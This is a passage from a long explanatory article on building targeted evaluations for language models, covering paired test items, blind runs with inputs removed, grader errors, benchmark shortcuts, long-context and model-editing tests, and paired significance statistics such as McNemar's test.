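| Short, one clause | 95% | 95% |
| Long, one clause | 88% | 89% |
| Short, two clauses | 72% | 73% |
| Long, two clauses | 30% | 40% |

For the old version, a long contract lowers the score by 95 − 88 = 7 points when the answer needs one clause and by 72 − 30 = 42 points when it needs two. The 35-point difference measures the difficulty of combining distant clauses, apart from the difficulty of long contracts and of using two clauses. For the new version, the difference is (73 − 40) − (95 − 89) = 27 points. So 8 of the 10 points gained on the targeted group are specific to it, and general improvements could account for the other 2.

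This arithmetic is less reliable when a control group scores near the top of the scale. A group at 95% can rise by only five points, so a general improvement that would be obvious at 30% could go unnoticed. The team can make the one-clause questions harder, for example by putting a double negative in the clause, until the old version gets perhaps two thirds of them right. It should also build all four versions of an item from the same lease and keep the first clause in a similar position, or the groups will differ in more than the two features.

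### Testing in both directions

The four sample items share a flaw: the answer to each is no. An assistant that refused every tenant would score 100%.

When Anthropic built tests of web search for Claude.ai, it included both queries that need a search, such as one about the weather, and queries that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as "who founded Apple?". A test with only the first kind would reward a model that searches for almost everything. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the test.

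Each of the contract team's items needs a paired version with the opposite answer. In the paired version of the long, two-clause item, the tenant was a month behind but has since paid in full, so clause 41 no longer applies and the answer is yes. The team should report missed exceptions and invented exceptions separately. If the fine-tuning taught the assistant to claim exceptions whether or not they apply, missed exceptions will fall and invented ones will rise.

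The twins also have to look alike, or a model can tell them apart without reading the contract. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions about images. In part of one benchmark, MM-UPD, the question text alone was enough to separate the two kinds perfectly, because the unanswerable questions had options removed or used standard wording. On the paper's own, more carefully balanced test, a classifier that received only the question did no better than chance. The twin above still mentions a debt for this reason: if debts appeared only in the cases where the tenant has no right to leave, a model could learn to answer from that word.

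### CheckList and what followed it

Pairs of items that differ in one respect have a longer history in language testing. In 2020, when most language systems did one job each, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted ideas from software testing into a method they named CheckList. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on several systems, including Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative:

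- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple items with known answers. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral. Google's service failed 54.2% of sentences of this kind.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change its sentiment, but switching locations changed the service's result in 20.8% of cases.
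- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make it more positive, but adding such phrases raised the service's score noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

The contract team could use a two-sentence contract as a minimum functionality test, with one sentence granting a right and the other suspending it. Rewording the tenant's question, as Harding and Sharadin's account suggests, is an invariance test, and rewriting clause 41 so that the answer changes is a directional test.

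Invariance tests, and many directional ones, need only a rule about how two outputs should relate, not a right answer for each item. The team could change the names in a thousand customer contracts and count how often the assistant's answer changes, without paying a lawyer to answer a thousand questions. However, an assistant that always answers no passes every invariance test, so these tests can only supplement items with known answers.

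Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people find faults. They gave 18 practitioners, in three groups of six, two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's capabilities and templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests and found 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 5.8 and 2.2 for those without help. The groups were small and participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though a separate rater's totals were nearly identical.

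In software engineering, a metamorphic test checks whether outputs follow a rule for how they should relate to each other. Researchers later applied these tests to general language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 such rules from earlier papers and used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests failed. Of 937 failures inspected by hand, only about 60% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool that automates these tests, and *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) extends the approach to agents.

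When four in every ten failures are false alarms, a lawyer should read a sample of the edited contracts before the contract team counts changed answers as mistakes. Even a seemingly harmless edit, such as replacing "one month" with "thirty days" in a lease, can move a deadline and change the correct answer.

### Running the test with the needed input removed

If a test item requires a piece of information, a system without it should do no better than chance. Evaluators can check this by removing the information and rerunning the items. Most of the evidence comes from tests of image understanding, where the required input is easy to remove.

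*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) ran text-only models on six popular image benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without any images, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. The vision version of Gemini Pro scored 44.4% with the images. Some benchmark questions contained their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?". Others needed only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska. The paper suggests asking instead for the capital of the area highlighted in the image. Models had probably memorised some of the remaining questions during training.

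The problem persists in later benchmarks and models. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. Guessing explains some of this remaining accuracy. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 43.8% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. Even so, more than half of its margin over guessing (23.8 of 41.5 points) did not depend on the images.

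Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was removed without changing the prompt. Evaluators who announce the missing input may therefore underestimate how many items a model can pass without it.

Removing every question that some model answers correctly without the image can remove too many, because some of those answers are lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues removed each question that any of three models got right without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 2,190 of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, and that count also includes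 lucky guesses. Several attempts per question without the image would separate lucky guesses from questions that can be answered without it.

The most relevant result for a team that fine-tunes a model is in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The questions in VSI-Bench are about the layout of rooms in videos, and a program generates them from templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 new questions from the same templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from learning patterns in the generated questions and answers, rather than from better spatial understanding. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2".

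Testing the original model blind would have missed much of this, because it had not yet learned the patterns. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest training a text-only model on four fifths of the test, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. This training raised a small model's blind score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7. It added little on MMMU, so blind success there comes mainly from general knowledge.

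The contract team should therefore run the missing-input check on both versions of its assistant. It could delete clause 41 from each lease and keep the question the same, which changes the correct answer to yes. If the old version answers yes and the new version still answers no, the fine-tuning has trained it to answer that tenants in arrears can't leave, regardless of the lease's terms. The team could also remove the whole contract, and the assistant should then answer that it can't tell.

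A carefully built test can pass such checks. On the test set in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 9% without the images. Some benchmark creators now run this check routinely. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, reports one run without the images and another without the questions, and *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds a run with only the answer options. This last check is especially important for multiple-choice tests. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task whose options had a fixed layout.

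### Grading the responses

Anthropic advises teams to grade with code where they can, with a language model where they need flexibility, and with people to check the other two. Code is fast and consistent, but it rejects valid answers its author didn't foresee. For the contract team, code can check whether a response cites clauses 8 and 41, a model can judge whether three paragraphs of advice mean "no", and lawyers can regrade a sample.

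It is easy to write code that checks the wrong thing. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a program with no language model scored 96.8 on a data retrieval benchmark where leading agents scored 97.5. The harness did the difficult steps itself, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicate rows, and the grader checked the form of the output but not whether the values were correct. Running a trivial program like this on a new test takes very little effort. The contract team could write one that always answers no and cites the first clause that mentions rent.

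Calibrating a model grader means comparing its verdicts with those of experts and revising its instructions until they mostly agree. Anthropic suggests grading each quality in a separate call and letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The contract team should also check where the grader and experts disagree separately for the old and new versions. If the new version writes more confidently and the grader favors confident writing, the score will rise even if the answers are no better. An overall agreement rate of, say, 95% could hide this bias.

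Many apparent capability errors are format errors, like the extra text around GPT-4's code. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology, ranked Claude Opus 5 seventh with a score of 0.406. The model had broken the required output format on three tasks, for example by renaming columns that the grader looked for. Without those tasks, it came second with 0.455, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.458.

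Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries. The contract team could record three results for each response: whether the software could read it, whether its answer was right, and whether it identified both clauses. A change that improves only the first result may still be worth releasing, but the team shouldn't describe it as an improvement in reasoning about contracts.

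Graders can also penalise good work. According to Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR found that the instructions for some of its tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader accepted only scores above it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

Even a correct fix makes scores hard to compare if it is applied to only some of them. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that public leaderboards list scores from different versions of the grading code in one column. After one announced correction to the benchmark τ²-bench, a model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Teams that save every response can use a corrected grader to regrade both the old and new models' responses.

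### The CORE-Bench correction

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% in two steps. The benchmark's creators got 42% with CORE-Agent, a harness they built to compare different companies' models. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and the score rose to 78%. Corrections to the grading then raised it to 95%.

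As a sensible precaution, the grader's creators had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range that the three results implied. The grader was strict about decimals because this range shrank to a single value when all three results were identical. The creators checked the rejected answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct, and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online. They hadn't noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

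Those corrections covered only answers the grader had rejected, so they could only raise the score. Nadgir and colleagues, who include several of the benchmark's creators, later examined the accepted answers too. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people then read those runs and all the failed ones. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20; four tasks had both. In one task, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. In another, it could get the required number by counting rows in a file, without reproducing anything.

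Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10, which left a test of 39. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code passed 35 of them, or 89.7%. With so few tasks, the difference from 95% could be chance, but the original 42% was still far too low. A team that reads only the failures will find only the errors that lowered the score, so the contract team should have a lawyer read some of the passes as well.

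Some models scored higher with Claude Code, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with CORE-Agent, so no single harness would have given every model its best result. The choice of harness is simpler for the contract team because its capability statement already specifies the product's own set-up.

### How a model could score well without the capability

Once the test is finished, shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on similar items until it scores 90%, then asking what that model still couldn't do. The example is PostTrainBench, in which agents have ten hours and one graphics processor to improve small language models. Its results are weaker evidence about whether AI can do AI research than they seem, because in most runs the two best agents found a recent, stronger model's outputs and trained the small model on them. Developers of the strongest models can't use that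 method, because they have no stronger model to copy.

The contract team can ask the same of its own test. Each route to a high score suggests a change to the items or the grader:

| How a model could pass without combining distant clauses | What to change |
|---|---|
| Always answer no | Give every item a twin whose answer is yes |
| Assume that the lease has the usual terms | Include unusual exceptions, and run the items with clause 41 deleted |
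| Search the contract for words in the question | Write the second clause in different words, such as "any sum outstanding" |
| Look near the end, where the program inserts exceptions | Vary the position and order of the two clauses |
| Cite a dozen clauses and hope that the right two are among them | Mark a response wrong if it relies on irrelevant clauses |
| Follow a cross-reference, such as "subject to clause 41" | Report items with and without cross-references separately |

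Unlike the other routes, following a cross-reference is a legitimate way to combine two clauses. Many real contracts contain cross-references, so removing those items would make the test less like the customers' work. But if the new version improves only where clause 8 refers to clause 41, the assistant has learned to follow references and will still miss exceptions without a cross-reference.

People who write a test are unlikely to see all its weaknesses. shash42 recommends training a small model on the items and reading its outputs, or giving the test's code and data to a coding agent and asking it how to raise the score. On one project, a coding agent's answer led shash42 to rethink the whole design. The contract team could do this in an afternoon, before paying lawyers to check several hundred questions.

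## Do targeted tests give different answers from the usual ones?

The hypothetical contract team would need weeks of lawyers' time to produce several hundred well-checked questions. That work is worthwhile only if the results could lead the team to a different decision than a ready-made test would. For a few kinds of change, researchers have run both kinds of test on the same models, and the conclusions often differ.

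### Longer inputs

Developers who extend a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, often check the result with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They plant one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack), ask the model about it, and repeat this with different needle depths and text lengths. *Nevermind* (2024) describes a common version in which the haystack consists of essays by Paul Graham and the needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park. The needle begins with nearly the same words as the question, "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?"

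The developers of Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, ran this test after training it to handle 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). According to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the model failed on longer texts before this training. Afterwards, it found the needle at almost every depth in texts of up to nearly 34,000 tokens.

A model can pass a needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks about a sentence (the "needle") hidden in a long text, by looking for the words of the question. *NoLiMa* (2025) introduced a benchmark that removes most of the overlap in wording between the question and the needle. In one item, the needle mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade contains fish and connect this with Stuart being vegan. GPT-4o got 99.3% of such questions right in short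 texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the 13 models tested fell much further. In a comparison that varied the wording, accuracy was 98.5% when the question shared words with the needle and 25.9% when it didn't.

Questions without shared words also require an extra inference, so the second comparison mixes two difficulties. The short-text scores help separate them by showing that GPT-4o could make the inferences when it had little to read. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that planted sentences are also easy to find because they are unrelated to the text around them. A clause about unpaid rent in a lease doesn't stand out in this way.

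The two kinds of test can disagree about a change as well as about a model. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares several ways to help a model use long texts without retraining it. Ms-PoE and Self-Extend alter how the model represents the positions of words, while LLMLingua-2 shortens the text by deleting words. The table gives accuracy at 32,000 tokens on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a more conventional question-answering task:

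| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | QA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 77.0% |
| Ms-PoE | 21.7% | 75.8% |
| Self-Extend | 22.8% | 77.4% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 13.2% | 49.4% |

A team that ran only QA-1 would probably reject Ms-PoE and Self-Extend as useless. On NoLiMa, Self-Extend raised the score by about a third, though the model still got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. LLMLingua-2 hurt performance on both tests.

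### Newer models and a change of prompt

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on NoLiMa's questions in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, using texts of up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens or more). They also built an easier test, in which the model has to combine two planted facts but the surrounding sentences are about other things.

On the easier test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on texts of up to 700,000 characters. The models differed more on NoLiMa's harder questions. GPT-5 answered all 16 correctly at 10,000 characters and 15 at a million. Sonnet 4.5 answered 14 correctly at 10,000 characters but only 8 at 700,000, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fell from 10 at 10,000 characters to 4 at a million. Gemini 3 Flash scored 11 on the shortest text and 13 on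 the longest, so its mistakes had little to do with length. With only 16 questions per length, differences of two or three aren't meaningful. Banerjee and colleagues also didn't run their newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on these questions.

Length still matters, despite GPT-5's near-perfect score. On *CorpusQA* (2026), whose questions require analyzing a whole collection of documents, GPT-5 scored 82.0% at 128,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.2% at that length to 50.7% at a million tokens.

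Banerjee and colleagues also tested the effect of asking the model to cite the lines that support its answer, a change any product team could make in an afternoon. On the easier test, this had no measurable effect on accuracy because the models were already close to 100%. On NoLiMa's questions, the Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, so a team would have to test it on its own model.

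### Retrieved passages instead of the whole text

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software cuts documents into pieces, ranks the pieces by similarity to the question and gives the model only the top few. A natural way to test this is to check whether the software finds something relevant.

Banerjee and colleagues cut 609 news articles into 6,296 pieces and used questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The top ten pieces contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. If the contract team's software had the same weakness, it would usually find clause 8 and leave out clause 41, and a test that required only one relevant clause would count that as a success.

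In a second experiment, the design with the higher average score did worse on the questions that had answers. Banerjee and colleagues asked 50 questions about scientific papers, 38 of which could be answered from the text. GPT-5 graded every model's answers, including its own, from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.480 with the full text of 11 papers and 0.550 with three retrieved paragraphs, grouped by paper. On the 38 answerable questions, however, it averaged 0.605 with the full text and 0.553 with retrieval. When the retrieval software missed the right paragraph, GPT-5 tended to reply that the question was unanswerable, which was the correct reply to the other 12 questions.

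A gap of 0.05 on 38 questions is two correct answers, but the other four proprietary models also did better on answerable questions with the full text than with retrieval. So did three open-weight models on 150 such questions. Banerjee and colleagues treat retrieval's advantage on unanswerable questions as an accident, but a customer might still care about it, since GPT-5 with the full text handled only one of the 12 correctly. The contract team could see from the separate scores, but not from the average, that it has to choose between missed answers and invented ones.

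### Edits to single facts

Researchers have replaced the usual test most often in model editing, which changes or adds a small number of weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced an editing method, ROME, and a benchmark, CounterFact, with three main measures. Suppose an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine:

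- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- The paraphrase score makes the same comparison for reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score covers similar subjects, such as the physicist Robert Millikan. It is the share of prompts for which the original answer is still more probable than the new one.

CounterFact includes the third measure because existing tests had missed a kind of damage. The older benchmark, zsRE, checks each edit against one unrelated fact chosen from a huge range. After ordinary fine-tuning on single facts, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but its neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Editing a fact about one physicist is much more likely to affect facts about other physicists than the date of a clock tower.

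The result was even clearer on the larger model GPT-J. Fine-tuning scored 100% on the edited facts and 96.6% on paraphrases, but only 10.3% on neighbours. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same three tests. CounterFact combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. For fine-tuning, the harmonic mean is 3 ÷ (1/100 + 1/96.6 + 1/10.3) = 25.5, whereas a plain average would be 69.0.

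*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) later used a stricter neighbour test, which changed the ranking again. All the methods scored lower on it, and a constrained form of fine-tuning preserved neighbouring facts best, ahead of ROME and its successor MEMIT.

None of these tests asks what else must be true if the new fact is. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built six tests of this. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, they check whether the model:

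- makes Prince a sibling of Carminowe too;
- gives Carminowe's profession when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings;
- includes Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- gives the same answer about Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name;
- still counts Tyka Nelson as a sibling;
- still names the same mother.

Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only questions about facts that the model had known beforehand. Every edit would therefore have passed the usual test. Average accuracy on the six tests was between 38% and 66%. Models nearly always handled the alias, but results on the first test varied widely. On that test, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more connected facts to update. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words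 "Imagine that", beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA.

### What realistic answers did to the success rates

The measures so far compare probabilities or look for the right name in a short output. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edited model would answer a user's question correctly. They collected 19,249 questions from three public datasets and tried to correct each model's wrong answers by editing it. Editing methods succeed about 96% of the time under the usual scoring. The average success rate across six methods was 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer normally after being edited.

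The new questions were not the cause. Across three models, the usual scoring gave 95.6% on both the new questions and zsRE, and 96.5% on CounterFact. Realistic scoring lowered these to 38.9%, 43.8% and 55.7%. Yang and colleagues identified four features of the usual scoring that inflated the results:

- The prompt contains the bare question used for the edit, with no instructions around it.
- The model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct previous tokens, even if it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have begun with "Pablo", the test supplies "Horacio" and asks what comes next.
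- The test ignores everything after the length of the correct answer.
- A partly correct answer earns partial credit for each matching token.

They then changed these features in experiments with Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions. Arranged in sequence, their results show how far each change lowers the success rate. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory:

| Scoring, with one more change in each row | FT-M | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
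|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Make the model continue from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Let a second model judge the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

For every method here except GRACE, the last step lowers scores the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one began with the expected "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". However, how much each step lowers the score depends on the order of the steps. With the bare question as the prompt, letting the model decide when to stop cut FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%.

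Some of this failure occurs because the model keeps writing after a correct answer, not because it lacks the knowledge. A product that shows only the first few words of each answer would hide many of these errors, so the realistic score is too harsh for it. But no product can use teacher forcing, because it requires the correct answer in advance. The usual scoring also failed to show which method was better. On Llama-2, it gave WISE 99.8% and ROME 95.5%, while realistic scoring gave them 21.6% and 58.5%.

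The contract team could make a similar mistake if its grader checked only the first word of each response. An assistant would pass if it wrote "No" and then explained that the tenant may give notice today.

Researchers still use the older measures. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) both score CounterFact by comparing probabilities, though the latter adds questions that depend on a second fact. Comparing probabilities takes little compute and shows whether an edit shifted the model towards the new answer, but it doesn't show what a user would read.

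### Usual tests that missed a gain

In most of these cases, the usual test gave too favorable a result. But at the code-review company Qodo, short coding tests missed what Claude Opus 4.5 had gained on longer work. Qodo then built an agent-based test, which according to Anthropic showed the gains much more clearly. This claim favors Anthropic's own model, and Anthropic published no scores to support it.

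Short tasks may not reveal such a gain because small improvements per step compound over longer tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its successor gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. On one-step tasks, the successor gains three points. On 30-step tasks, the success rate rises from about 21% (0.95³⁰) to about 55% (0.98³⁰). Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the true effect could be smaller or larger, depending on whether the new model is also better at fixing them.

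### Where the usual tests were good enough

We can't tell from these cases how often targeted tests change the conclusion, because researchers published most of them to show that existing tests fall short. Few researchers write papers to report that an existing test was adequate. Yang and colleagues call their work an existence proof rather than an exhaustive assessment. Most of the models in the editing studies are also small and several years old.

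In a fair number of cases, the same papers show the usual and targeted tests agreeing, and these cases carry some weight because they don't help the papers' argument. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits to a model, average success under realistic scoring fell to about 10%. The usual scoring was enough to show the collapse for several methods. For ROME on Llama-2, it gave 11.4%, compared with 0.1% under realistic scoring, and both figures are too low for the model to be released. The usual scoring was still misleading for WISE, at 80.2% compared with 19.5%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that the standard neighbourhood score also gives an early warning, because it declines steadily as ROME edits accumulate, while the efficacy score stays near 100%.

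Paraphrased questions also revealed a weakness in GRACE. On Llama-2, it scored 98.3% on the original wording of Yang and colleagues' questions but only 38.3% on reworded ones, even with the usual scoring. That gap would have been good reason to doubt the method before anyone ran the realistic test, in which it scored 1.2%. Paraphrases didn't reveal the weakness in WISE, which scored 87.7% on them.

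Human readers partly confirmed the original CounterFact results. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact, a preference in line with the automatic scores. They also found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent, which the automatic fluency score did not show.

For retrieval, a simple measure predicted the direction of change in answer quality. Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before indexing them. The share of questions for which the top ten paragraphs contained all the evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Scores on the answerable questions then improved for all five models, by 0.03 to 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale, although the smallest gain is within the margin of error. The retrieval measure needs no language model to write answers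 and no judge to grade them, so a team could use it to screen many changes and run the full test on the best few.

In several of the cases where the tests agreed, scores on the usual test could still change, and its questions required much of what the targeted test required. Needle tests on which every model scores close to 100% fail the first condition, and a search measure that gives credit for any relevant passage fails the second. Benchmarks also tend to agree when they rank many different models, but this is weak evidence that they will agree about a single change to one model.

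The contract team could check whether it needs its expensive test every time by running both the distant-clause questions and a public long-document benchmark on its next five or six changes, and recording which decision each would have led to. If both tests keep leading to the same decision for one kind of change, such as a lower reasoning effort, the public benchmark may be enough for routine checks of that kind.

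## How large must a test be to show a difference between two versions?

Suppose the contract team tests two versions of its assistant on 400 distant-clause questions of mixed difficulty. The old version gets 240 right (60%), and the fine-tuned version gets 264 right (66%). Before the team credits the fine-tuning with a 6-point gain, it needs to know how likely a gap that large would be by chance. A larger test would make such a gap less likely to arise by chance, but it wouldn't rule out other causes, such as a change in the harness between the two runs.

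### Where chance comes in

Chance first affects which questions are in the test. The lawyers could have written 400 other questions that fit the capability statement equally well, and the two versions would have scored slightly differently on them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, its total would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that one model is better.

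Models also give different answers to the same question. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to change part of the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Both used temperature 0, at which the model should always choose its most probable next token. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which grow as the run continues.

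Finally, training involves chance, because a random seed sets details such as the order of the training data. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models from scratch three times each and found that, for some training data, accuracy had a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of as much as 2 points between runs. Fine-tuning may vary less. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.3 points across three training runs of its method. The contract team can ignore this source of variation if it is only deciding whether to release the model it has, but it has to train more than once to learn whether its training data would help again.

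### The paired difference

Both versions answered the same 400 questions, so the team can compare them question by question:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 220 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 44 | 116 |

The paired difference for an item is the new version's score minus the old version's. It is +1 for the 44 items gained, −1 for the 20 items lost and 0 for the other 336. The average is (44 − 20)/400 = 0.06, which is the 6-point gain.

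The standard error estimates how far this average would typically fall from the true difference if the team repeated the comparison with new questions. It depends on the variance of the paired differences, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squared difference is 1 for each of the 64 questions whose result changed and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 64/400 − 0.06² = 0.1564. Averaging 400 independent questions divides the variance by 400, so the standard error is √(0.1564/400) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2 to 10 points.

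If the team looks only at the two totals, it has to treat them as results on unrelated tests and add the variances of the two scores. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.66 × 0.34/400) = 0.034, or 3.4 points, and the interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, which includes zero.

Pairing helps because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. For old scores A and new scores B, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance is positive when the two versions succeed and fail on the same questions, which lowers the variance, but an unpaired comparison leaves that term out. In the contract example, the team would need almost three times as many questions to get the same precision without pairing.

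Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since the team only has to save the result for each item. But both versions must be tested on exactly the same items. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, rejected one of her planned comparisons because one system would have received an altered copy of the code under the same task name.

### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong scores, McNemar's test gives a quick answer using only the items that changed. If the two versions were equally good, each changed item would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so 64 changed items should include about 32 gains, with a standard deviation of 4. The team's 44 gains are 12 above that, or three standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of the number of standard deviations, in this case 9. It also equals the squared difference between gains and losses divided by their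 sum, (44 − 20)²/64. Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time, and values of 9 or more about 0.3% of the time.

The test shows why two gains of about two points can support different conclusions. When Mitra and Mahmud rewrote a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, 31 of 393 answers improved and 23 got worse. The statistic is 8²/54 = 1.2, so chance could easily explain the gain. When Sheng and Lu replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, about 428 of 3,000 answers improved and 365 got worse. The statistic is 63²/793 = 5.0, which chance alone would rarely produce.

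Even a few losses on easy questions can be convincing evidence of a difference. If an update breaks 12 routine answers and fixes 2, the statistic is 10²/14 = 7.1. If it fixes 20 hard questions and breaks 10, the net change is also 10, but the statistic is only 10²/30 = 3.3.

### Choosing the number of items

Before paying lawyers to write items, the team can work out how many it needs. It first chooses δ, the smallest true difference that would change its decision. It then runs both versions on a pilot set to estimate d, the share of items on which their results differ.

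A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold in 80% of tests, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further away, so δ must equal 2.8 standard errors. The squared standard error is (d − δ²)/n, where n is the number of items. Since 2.8² = 7.84, this gives:

n = 7.84 × (d − δ²)/δ²

This is a special case of Miller's formula, for right-or-wrong scores with one answer per item. With d = 0.16, as in the contract example, the team needs about 340 items to detect a 6-point difference and about 1,390 to detect a 3-point difference. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of items:

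| Share of items that differ | 3-point difference | 6-point difference | 12-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
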